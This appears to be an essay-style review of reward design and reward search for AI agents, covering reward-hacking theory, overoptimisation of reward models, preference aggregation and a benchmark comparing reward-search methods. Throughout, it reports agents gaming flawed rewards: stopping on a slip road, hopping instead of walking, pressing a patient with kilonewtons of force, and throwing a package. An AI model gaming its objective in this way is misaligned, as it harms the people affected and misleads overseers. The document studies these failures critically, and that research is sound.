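$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits for less. A small change to the policy shifts these frequencies slightly. If two reward functions weigh the possible shifts differently, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other. The exceptions are a reward function that no shift affects and a pair that always agree on which shifts are improvements.

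The result changes when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues show that, if at least two of those policies behave differently, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. They give the example of a robot that can clean any of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding the attic and bedroom equally makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

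Reward search involves both situations. When a car trains on a candidate reward function, it can adjust its policy in endless small ways, so the strict theorem suggests that any realistic reward function for considerate driving is hackable. The raters then choose among at most 112 finished policies, and a safe proxy could exist for that set. But the theorem gives no method for finding one, and it applies to step-by-step reward functions, whereas the raters vote on video clips.

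The theorem is weak evidence about practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward function won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts even policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition that compares the result with a base policy, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward. In its traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, so hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes commutes longer than they are with typical human driving.

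### What happened when agents optimised flawed rewards

Reward hacking can be common when rewards are flawed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine deliberately flawed reward functions across four environments: traffic control, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Agents of different sizes were trained on these functions, and their true reward was measured separately. Under five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

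One of the sudden drops involved a simulated motorway where a car had to merge from a slip road. The true goal included short journeys for everyone, but the flawed reward favoured a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, and their behaviour did not reveal the flaw. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so the many cars already on the motorway could keep their speed.

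In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, though not the merging car, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, so testing for a correlation would not have exposed the flaw. They also built detectors that compared each policy with one people had already approved, but every detector did badly on at least one problem.

In these experiments, Pan and colleagues trained agents on one fixed reward function. In a human-guided search, a rater who saw the car sitting on the slip road would probably vote against it, and the search would then discard the reward function. A flaw would therefore survive only if the raters also failed to reject the behaviour it produced.

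Gao and colleagues studied what happens when the judge itself is the flawed target. They worked with language models and the reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which predict people's preferences. To have a known standard of real quality, they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the top-scoring one. In both cases, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For the method of keeping the best answer, the true score followed

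$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the early gain and the later decline, so the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. More data and larger reward models gave better results. Surprisingly, given what Pan and colleagues had found, a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

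Errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality cannot cause the eventual fall. Heavy-tailed errors could, but when Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two openly available reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers suspect instead that the errors depend on quality, since the features that earn an answer too high a score may also make it bad.

Overtaking shows how that could happen, since moving across the lane and back to leave enough room can look unsteady. Suppose the wide pass is one unit better in real quality but loses two units because it looks less steady. It ends up one unit behind, and the search keeps the close pass. More generally, if quality and error are jointly normal, each extra unit of judged score changes expected real quality by

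$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V+X)}$$

units. This is negative when each unit of real quality costs, on average, more than one unit of favourable error. No exotic distribution is needed, and a larger search then makes the winner worse.

Recent work has made the role of human data clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the basic experiment with newer models, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

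$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$, the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$, is how far optimisation may move the model. This rule explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimisation behaves much like picking the best of many normally distributed values from noisy comparisons, which is close to the worked example of 112 cars.

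It also means that collecting many more votes brings only a modest improvement. When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,400 to nearly two million, raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Reward search itself shows signs of the same problem, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found policies that scored well on benchmarks through unnatural behaviour.

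### Whether the replies succeed

Supporters can accept that raters err but answer that the search is too small to find many of the errors, so they matter little. The numbers partly support this. On Gao and colleagues' formula, picking the best of 112 candidates corresponds to a distance $K$ of about 3.7. Their experiments went as far as the best of 60,000, a distance of about 10. The logarithm of 1,400 is about 7.2, so Aouad and colleagues' rule also gives no sign that REvolve searched harder than its votes could support. However, constants measured on language models may not carry over to driving.

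A small search is therefore a reasonable defence against extreme errors that occur once in many thousands of candidates. It doesn't help much with ordinary errors. In the worked example, error supplied half of the winner's advantage with only 112 candidates. A small search also fails against an error that favours a common behaviour. If half the cars in the first generation pass too closely and raters like how calm they look, even a small search will include many cars that the raters wrongly favour.

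Another reply is that people judge new clips in every generation, whereas the reward models in these experiments were fixed, so an error need not keep helping the same candidate. New votes do correct chance errors, but REvolve gives up some of this benefit by reusing votes from earlier generations when it recalculates the ratings. Hazra and colleagues reused votes to reduce the number of new ones they needed.

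The final comparison used new raters, so lucky votes during the search cannot explain REvolve's lead over the expert-written reward. But the new raters would still share any error that people in general make about such clips. Suppose that in the worked example half of the error variance is random and half is common to all raters. The winner's judged score of 3.6 then consists of 1.8 units of real quality, 0.9 of luck and 0.9 of shared error. New raters would remove the luck and score it 2.7 on average, but adding more raters would not remove the 0.9 of shared error.

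The most promising reply is that raters can say what is wrong, so the search has more than scores to go on. Krcah's experience supports this, since he learned more from one look at a toppling creature than from its score. It also shows the limits of correction, because his first fix stopped the search from producing towers, but it then produced pole-vaulters. In REvolve, raters comment by ticking boxes, so they can report only the faults that someone thought to list.

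*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to use feedback to correct a flawed reward function, and proves that the corrected one cannot be hacked in the looser sense that *Correlated Proxies* defines. This means an agent that optimises it won't score lower on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. The protection this gives depends on the reference policy. If that policy is typical human driving, and typical drivers pass cyclists at one metre, the guarantee still allows a car to pass that closely.

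## The case that norms are more than what raters prefer

Even if raters never misjudged a clip, the search would keep only the driving they prefer, which some critics argue can differ from the driving that road users owe one another.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long held that nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance and a court can't verify all the ones they do foresee. A reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for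 every possible prompt and answer.

Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks the vase. She can also tell when the implied term lapses. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will harm their recovery.

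The worker is predicting what her community would judge to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard teaching a machine to make such predictions as a separate research programme from teaching it preferences. A preference is one person's ranking of two options, whereas a norm emerges from the way many people act and respond to one another, and will "not be reducible to preferences". In their view, preferences often depend on norms. A driver may prefer to wait behind a cyclist partly because she expects other people to condemn a close pass.

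People also internalise penalties as guilt and shame, so they can follow norms even when they won't be caught. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Adam Smith's idea that we learn to view our own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". The equivalent for a car would be a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful, whether or not anyone is watching. A reward search could find something similar, since a reward term for the gap to the cyclist would apply at every training step, whether or not that step was filmed. However, the votes don't favour that reward function over one that lacks the term but produces equally good clips.

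Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They object that the word "preference" covers several different judgements. Most people might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, but answer differently when asked whether it should write them, given the law and the writers' claims. Similarly, a rater could be right to prefer the faster car as a passenger and to condemn it as a cyclist.

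This objection is weaker if raters are answering the right question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who label data for language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is already a judgement about a standard. Raters asked which car treated the cyclist properly would also be judging by a standard. Their votes would be evidence about the norm, although it could be poor evidence. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that learns from their majority view will almost certainly cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom the harm affects most directly, since they also tend to know more about it. For overtaking, that would mean recruiting cyclists.

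### A 60–40 vote on merging

Asking a better question doesn't help if the raters disagree about the answer. Suppose 60 per cent prefer a car that merges assertively, pushing into small gaps to keep traffic moving. The other 40 per cent find this unacceptable and prefer a patient car that waits for a larger gap. The assertive car wins 60 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to an Elo lead of

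$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 70$$

points. This is a modest lead, but the search keeps the higher-rated car, so assertive merging survives and the minority gets nothing it asked for. More votes only make that outcome more certain. If the cars meet 25 times, with a new rater each time, the assertive car wins a majority of the meetings about 85 per cent of the time. With 200 meetings, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time.

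The rating also doesn't distinguish noise from real disagreement. Ten raters who can barely tell the cars apart, and who each choose the assertive one six times in ten, produce the same 70 points as six who like it and four who would ban it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback on these grounds. The method treats each person's choices as noisy reports of one true reward, so when people really differ, fitting the reward model becomes a flawed and opaque vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups.

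*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same split. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like caveats, training on the average produces a model that answers directly and serves the 40 per cent badly. The paper favours adapting models to individual users. That works less well for a car merging into traffic, because the driver it cuts in front of is not its user.

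Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's rankings into one decision, has identified the voting rule at work. The Elo formula uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, this model ranks options by their Borda score,

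$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

which is the chance that a random person prefers option $y$ to an alternative $y'$ drawn at random from the pool. Elo ratings from a few hundred votes only approximate this ranking, but they should share its tendencies.

The search tends to favour compromise. Suppose there is a third car, which merges into medium-sized gaps. The 60 per cent rank the cars assertive, medium, patient, and the 40 per cent rank them medium, patient, assertive. The assertive car still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but the medium car wins 70 per cent because everyone prefers it to the patient one. The search now keeps the medium car, even though most raters prefer the assertive one.

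This result is better for the minority, but it is fragile. Suppose the search produces three near-copies of the assertive car, and raters split evenly when comparing any two of the four. Each assertive car now wins 54 per cent of its comparisons and the medium car wins 52 per cent, so assertive merging ranks first again even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect in language models, which can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Reward search may be just as vulnerable, because a mutation that changes one component of a reward program can easily produce a car that drives almost like its parent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters who understand the rule could also exploit it by voting strategically.

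A different voting rule would have its own biases. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each choose a different winner. In their example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the chance of such a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows.

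A search aimed at norms could be based on which behaviour people find acceptable. In the merging example, nobody objected to waiting for a larger gap, although the majority liked it less. The patient car would therefore be acceptable to everyone and the assertive car to only 60 per cent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a similar approach, using standards that people negotiate and that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

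It is difficult to decide which rejections are reasonable, but an unrestricted veto would let one nervous rater forbid merging altogether. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for ignoring a minority's preferences when it is ethically important to consider them. Outvoting the 40 per cent might wrong them if they are the drivers who have to brake, but not if they simply dislike brisk acceleration. A pairwise vote doesn't record which is the case. A group this divided may also have no norm about merging, but the search would still select a winner.

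### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Even a group in complete agreement might want something that the usual kind of reward function can't represent. Most reward functions are Markov, which means they score an action using only the current state, with no separate memory of what came before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no such function can express certain tasks. In one version of the result, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses it if all of those policies earn the maximum and every other policy earns less.

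One of their examples translates easily to driving. Suppose a road has two narrow bridges, and the car meets the same oncoming driver at both. Courtesy requires taking turns, so a car that goes first at one bridge should yield at the other, in either order. Let $x_G$ and $x_Y$ be the rewards for going and yielding at the first bridge, and $y_G$ and $y_Y$ the discounted rewards at the second. The totals for the two courteous policies add up to

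$$(x_G + y_Y) + (x_Y + y_G) = (x_G + y_G) + (x_Y + y_Y)$$

The right-hand side is the sum for the two discourteous policies, always going and always yielding. Because the two sums are equal whatever the rewards, the courteous policies can't both earn more than both discourteous ones. If both courteous policies earn the maximum, so does a car that always goes.

An engineer could fix this by adding a record of the first bridge to the state, so that the reward function can reward yielding after going. REvolve's list of variables has no such record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that a reward function can reward keeping a promise only if the state records that the agent made it.

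*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another solution by proving that several separate reward scores can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random. REvolve's programs can't use this solution because they add their components into one total. A designer could also settle for a car that always goes first at the first bridge and yields at the second, which an ordinary reward can express. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out training a courteous car for this road, though a car that always follows the same order isn't really taking turns.

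Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and inexpressible sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results are weak evidence of how often real norms are inexpressible, since norms, unlike random sets, usually have some internal logic.

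Two of their other results bear more directly on norms. It may be possible to express a task in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them, which matters if the same norm has to hold on every road. Reward also can't separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines this counterexample. The difference matters for norms, even if an engineer may not care about it, because a norm covers what a driver would do as well as what the driver does. For example, if the training roads have no bicycles, a car that would squeeze past a cyclist earns the same reward as one that would wait.

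### Byrnes's argument from the human brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the prospect of brain-like AI, thinks suitable reward functions exist but that researchers have barely looked for them. He remarks that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He argues that the brain uses reinforcement learning, and that its reward function consists of innate drives, including drives to avoid pain, to eat when hungry and several social ones. People with this reward function at least sometimes become compassionate and follow norms. Nobody has a good theory of how this happens, and Byrnes wants a research field devoted to it.

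His main complaint is that almost all existing reward functions judge only outward behaviour. A penalty for lying and stealing is therefore a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable agent to learn the difference. He argues that human social drives also respond to thoughts. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, and feel a little pride when they imagine how someone they admire would react.

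Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its sense of other people mainly when they are present. This would explain why people don't unlearn their concern for absent friends just because neglecting them goes unpunished. He stresses that the hypothesis needs much more evidence. If it is right, an agent may need a reward that depends on its own beliefs to follow a norm when nobody is watching. The reward programs that REvolve and Eureka search over use the simulator's variables instead.

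One reader asked why anyone should think the brain has a reward function. Byrnes replied that neuroscientists do disagree about this, but that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning. He thinks the brain fits the older psychological sense of the term, in which animals learn from the consequences of their actions, though it may not run the algorithms in current AI papers.

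Others objected to Byrnes's comparison between a human, who learns to drive in about 30 hours, and self-driving cars, which took many years and billions of dollars. They pointed out that the learner already has years of everyday experience, and that people have spent more than a century adapting roads, signs and licensing rules to human drivers. Byrnes answered that he doesn't attribute human abilities to a better reward function. That answers the objection about skill, but a similar objection applies to courtesy. Considerate drivers grew up among people who set examples and scolded them, so their courtesy shows what a reward function can do together with a society.

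A reader also proposed something close to reward search, which was to simulate many interacting agents and look for reward functions that work well. Byrnes replied that even a very sophisticated search is useless if every candidate leads to bad behaviour, and compared such a set of candidates to a "100-dimensional snake pit". He thinks theory must first identify a set that contains some good reward functions. Trial and error could then help set the strength of each drive, although an AI tuned in simulation might turn out to care about other AIs and not about people.

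### Evolving rewards for cooperation

Wang, Hughes and colleagues had earlier used such a search to find cooperative rewards, at least in simple games, in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). Groups of five agents collected apples worth one point each on a grid. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too quickly ruins the orchard.

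The researchers trained each agent on its own points plus an extra reward. A neural network with two hidden units calculated the extra reward from the points each player had recently earned, and an evolutionary search adjusted the network's weights. Without the extra reward, the group's total settled at around 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

The result depended on what the search selected for. When each agent had its own reward network, randomly matched groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because evolution tended to produce selfish agents. Wang and colleagues then gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. These agents learned to cooperate in both games, about as well as agents with a hand-designed aversion to inequality. In Cleanup, a network that rewarded agents when other players were rewarded was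 enough, while Harvest seemed to need something more complex.

Wang and colleagues suggest that, in humans, a shared reward network could represent a "cultural norm" that spreads when groups that hold it do well. The comparison is partly reasonable, since the players share a motive that restrains each of them for the group's benefit. But the experiment doesn't show that they expect anything of one another. Players could give up one point to fine another player 50, but in Harvest the groups with the better-performing version of the shared network fined each other less than groups with individual networks did.

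The total also doesn't measure how evenly the group divides the apples. Shares in Cleanup were generally less equal than in Harvest, even when the total was high. The agents could see one another's rewards perfectly, which drivers can't. The lesson for reward search is that the fitness measure must include everyone the behaviour affects. Selecting an overtaking car only for its passengers' comfort gives it no incentive to protect the cyclist, just as a selfish agent has no incentive to clean the water.

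### Asking a language model about morals

Another approach is to get the missing standards from a language model. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, tested this with the vase problem. An agent on a ten-by-ten grid had to collect a key and reach an exit, with a vase on the shortest path. GPT-3.5, prompted to act as a "socially and morally aware person", scored the consequences of touching each object from −10 to 10. The agent received these scores as extra reward and also used them to avoid risky moves while exploring. After training, it never hit the vase, whereas an ordinary agent hit it 215 times in 300 test runs.

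The language model supplied the implied term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, but the task was easy. Wang had specified in advance that touching the vase would break it, so the model only had to determine whether breaking a vase is bad. The experiment also didn't include a context in which breaking it would be the right thing to do.

A second test exposed a problem with adding up moral scores. One route to the exit required killing a person, which the model scored at −10, and the other required breaking ten vases at −3 each. The totals were −10 and −30, so the reward favoured killing the person. With these scores, breaking even four vases would count as worse than killing someone. Wang corrected this by having the model compare whole routes and adding a small bonus to every step of the one it preferred. By the end, the agent had avoided the person in ten consecutive test runs.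 The correction worked because the model judged the outcome as a whole instead of scoring each act separately.

The third test varied whether the prompt described a public or a private place. In the public setting, the agent avoided showering and changing clothes but still ate a hamburger. In the private setting, it did all three. The model could adjust its scores to the setting, but the agent didn't have to work out where it was, because Wang's prompt supplied that information.

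Wang also asked 15 people to score five of the events. The model's scores matched their averages or fell within the range of their answers, except for eating in public. The model had scored eating in a restaurant, while some of the people were thinking of public transport. The average of their answers would be a poor guide to either place.

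## Whether a higher score means behaviour people recognise as right

The 15 people in Wang's test scored written descriptions of events. A more direct check is to show people what trained agents do and compare their judgements with the scores that a search is meant to raise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, makes that comparison across several kinds of task.

### Six methods on equal terms

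The researchers rebuilt 14 published reward-search methods in one framework, called BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design). Each method runs the same loop with its own settings, such as how many reward functions to write per round and how to choose among them. Methods that share a step use the same code for it. The original papers used different language models, learning algorithms and training times, so it was hard to tell why one method had done better than another.

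The study compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten come from Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. Five come from Gym MuJoCo, where simple bodies hop, swim, reach or balance a pole. In the four from Assistax, a robot arm feeds a simulated patient, brushes the patient's teeth, scratches an itch or repositions a weak arm. The last two, from HumanoidBench, require a humanoid to walk and to crawl through a tunnel. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, wrote every reward function without seeing the reference reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and each policy got the same amount of training as the others on its benchmark. The sixth, CARD, tries one reward function at a time and trained only four policies per search.

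REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. On HumanoidBench it finished behind RDA, which uses a model to rate how well each policy completed the task, based on frames of its behaviour. No other method consistently beat its rivals by more than the margin of error.

However, REvolve used no human raters here. It favoured the reward functions whose policies earned the most reference reward or, on Meta-World, succeeded most often. Its win therefore provides no evidence about the human votes that guided the original driving search.

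The researchers also tested 30 design choices across nine tasks. Most had no clear effect on the benchmark score, including many of the researchers' own ideas. Four clearly helped: judging each policy at the point in training where its own reward peaked, summarising the feedback, using task success as fitness, and giving the language model four turns of history. The researchers then tried 24 configurations based on RDA on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one that beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method, ERA-U, chooses reward functions by a model judge's ratings, while ERA-S chooses them by reference reward and is otherwise identical. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, though only ERA-S had a clear lead over REvolve.

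This ranking uses the same Elo scale as REvolve's human ratings, but without human votes. When two methods are compared on a task, the one with the higher benchmark score wins, so a method could rank first without anyone having watched its robots move.

### What two people saw in 257 clips

To find out what the scores meant, two of the study's authors rated 257 clips. Each clip showed one policy attempting one of 22 tasks, the original 21 plus washing a patient in bed. The researchers chose clips with a range of benchmark scores and hid which method had produced each one. The raters marked clips out of five for completion and for naturalness, meaning how well the behaviour matched their own expectations. They rated the MuJoCo clips for completion only.

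The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation measures how similarly the two rank the clips, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task group | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
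| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

On Meta-World the raters mostly agreed with the score, probably because anyone can see whether a drawer is open. MuJoCo scores often depend on speed, which is harder to judge by eye. The raters gave Assistax policies nearly twice as much credit as the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench they gave less than a third as much credit as the benchmark did, because they didn't regard much of the movement as walking or crawling.

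The two low correlations are hard to interpret. The interval for Assistax is so wide that people and the benchmark might agree almost as well as on Meta-World, or not at all. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave most clips very low marks, which left little variation for any score to match, so the difference between the averages is more informative than the correlation.

Across the 214 clips rated for both naturalness and completion, naturalness correlated more strongly with the raters' view of completion (0.83) than with the benchmark score (0.47). When people thought a robot had done its task, they usually thought it had done it in a reasonable way. However, of the 75 clips with a completion rating of at least 0.75, 11 (about 15 per cent) had a naturalness rating of 0.25 or less.

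The researchers chose these 75 clips to span the range of scores, so that share doesn't estimate how often reward search produces unnatural behaviour. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would put the share anywhere from about 8 to 24 per cent. The share also leaves out most of the strangest movement, because a humanoid that scored well by flailing usually counted as having failed the task, not as having done it unnaturally. HumanoidBench's average completion rating was 0.10, so it can have supplied at most nine of the 75 clips.

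The raters also agreed with each other more on completion (0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). The researchers conclude that naturalness is harder to agree on. This is plausible, but the naturalness figure is based on only 17 clips that both people rated, and the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. They also gave identical marks more often for naturalness (53 per cent of shared clips) than for completion (42 per cent). The raters' stated confidence is better evidence that naturalness is harder to judge on some tasks than on others. They were highly confident in all 73 of their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, but in only 60 per cent on Meta-World and 47 per cent on Assistax.

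Both raters knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. This is a common weakness in the field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reward learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been validated with human participants other than the authors. The BIRD researchers reply that their main claim is negative, and that most people would agree the behaviour looked unnatural. That is easy to accept for the humanoids but less convincing for the care tasks, where the raters were often unsure.

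### Walking rewards that pay for hopping

The clearest failures were on HumanoidBench. Of its 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed while walking or crawling. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for this benchmark, 70 were the lowest possible.

Reinforcement learning is known for producing odd movement, so the researchers tested whether the learning algorithm was the cause by writing two policies by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The reward for walking multiplies scores for an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort, but it doesn't require the humanoid to take alternate steps or face the way it is going.

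This result supports the sceptics' claim that a search keeps whatever its judge overrates. It also shows that a small search can be enough for this to happen. When a reward function gives high scores to many kinds of movement besides walking, a search that trains 40 policies has a good chance of finding one of them.

The raters easily saw that the humanoids weren't walking properly. Supporters of human judgement can therefore argue that a search guided by the raters' votes would probably have discarded these reward functions. The study didn't test this, because none of its searches used human votes, but people outside a research team do notice such movement. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 students watched pairs of ten-second clips of two humanoids that earned similar rewards on most tasks. One had learned each task directly, and the other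 had first learned to follow recordings of human movement. The students judged the second more natural in 96 per cent of responses and the two equal in the rest. On a staircase, the first humanoid earned more reward by rolling up the steps.

Training can also reward naturalness directly, using recordings of people. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to distinguish an agent's movements from recorded human ones, and rewards the agent for movements that the network can't distinguish from the recorded ones. No rater has to define or vote on natural movement. But the agent learns how people usually behave, so recordings of drivers who squeeze past bicycles would teach a driving agent to do the same.

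### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

The scratching task produced a failure that would be much harder to see. In this task, from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a robot must reach a random point on a patient's arm, press with 3 newtons of force and move its tool at 0.1 metres per second. One policy in the BIRD study scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed with over 3 kilonewtons, which is more than a thousand times the intended force and roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Citing a technical specification for robots that work beside people, the researchers say this force would cause severe pain.

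A total reward can easily hide a single violent step. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and the task reward for scratching can't exceed 1,000 points. Unless the reward specifically penalises extreme force, one violent step lowers the total by only about one point in a thousand. But a patient wouldn't judge the experience by its average, and a norm against hurting people applies to every step.

Assistax has a second formula, the preference reward, that does measure how the robot treats the patient. It compares the robot's force and speed with ranges the patient prefers and subtracts points for repeated poking. The scratching policy scored badly on it, but the searches selected reward functions by the ordinary reference reward or by a model judge's completion rating, so a poor preference score did not count against a function.

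This case is a problem for relying on human judgement. A video doesn't show force, and the raters already gave Assistax policies more credit than the benchmark did, so they might well have kept this policy if they had been choosing the winner. A formula written in advance detected what people watching a clip could easily miss, which is the reverse of what happened with the humanoids.

It fits better with the argument that norms are more than raters' preferences, because the patient, like the cyclist, experiences something that the viewer doesn't. But the patient's own preferences are also hard to satisfy in general. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained simulated patients with 610 combinations of preferences, then trained robots with five patients and tested them with 625 others. In this deliberately difficult test, the robots did noticeably worse with the new patients, almost entirely because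 they adapted badly to new preferences. A norm can set an outer limit that varies less between patients. For example, patients may disagree about whether a firm scratch is pleasant, but none would want a force of three kilonewtons.

The figure may not hold for a real robot. Hinckeldey and colleagues built the simulator from rigid shapes to keep it fast, and they acknowledge that soft bodies would suit assistive tasks better. Skin gives way under pressure, so the same movement could produce quite a different force on a real arm. The case shows that a policy can do well on the reference reward while failing badly at gentleness, but a single example can't establish how often searches produce dangerous contact.

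### When a model judges the behaviour

If people are too expensive to include in every round, a model judge could watch the behaviour. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that method, reports a case where it helped. A humanoid was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka, which selects by success rate, found policies that delivered the package by throwing it.

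RDA's early policies also delivered the package, but by leaning on it with the torso. The model judge reported that the hands were barely touching the box. The language model then changed the reward so that pushing the box forward earned nothing unless both hands touched it. Over five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a 0-to-1 scale, while Eureka's policy scored 0.28. When Lee and colleagues added the visual analysis to a version of Eureka, the average score on this task and a plug-insertion task rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

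These results are independent evidence that an agent can succeed at a task while ignoring how it was supposed to do it, and that feedback on how it does the task can help. But a second language model, GPT-4.1, rated the videos of the final behaviour instead of people, so any mistake it shared with the judge inside the search would have gone unnoticed. The instruction also stated that the humanoid should maintain contact. The BIRD researchers point out that task descriptions usually omit much of how a task should be done, often including courtesy. A model judge can enforce an unstated requirement only if it identifies it without being told.

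In the BIRD study, Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward functions and also served as the model judge. On low-scoring policies, its completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. The judge was therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which a successful search has to do in its later rounds.

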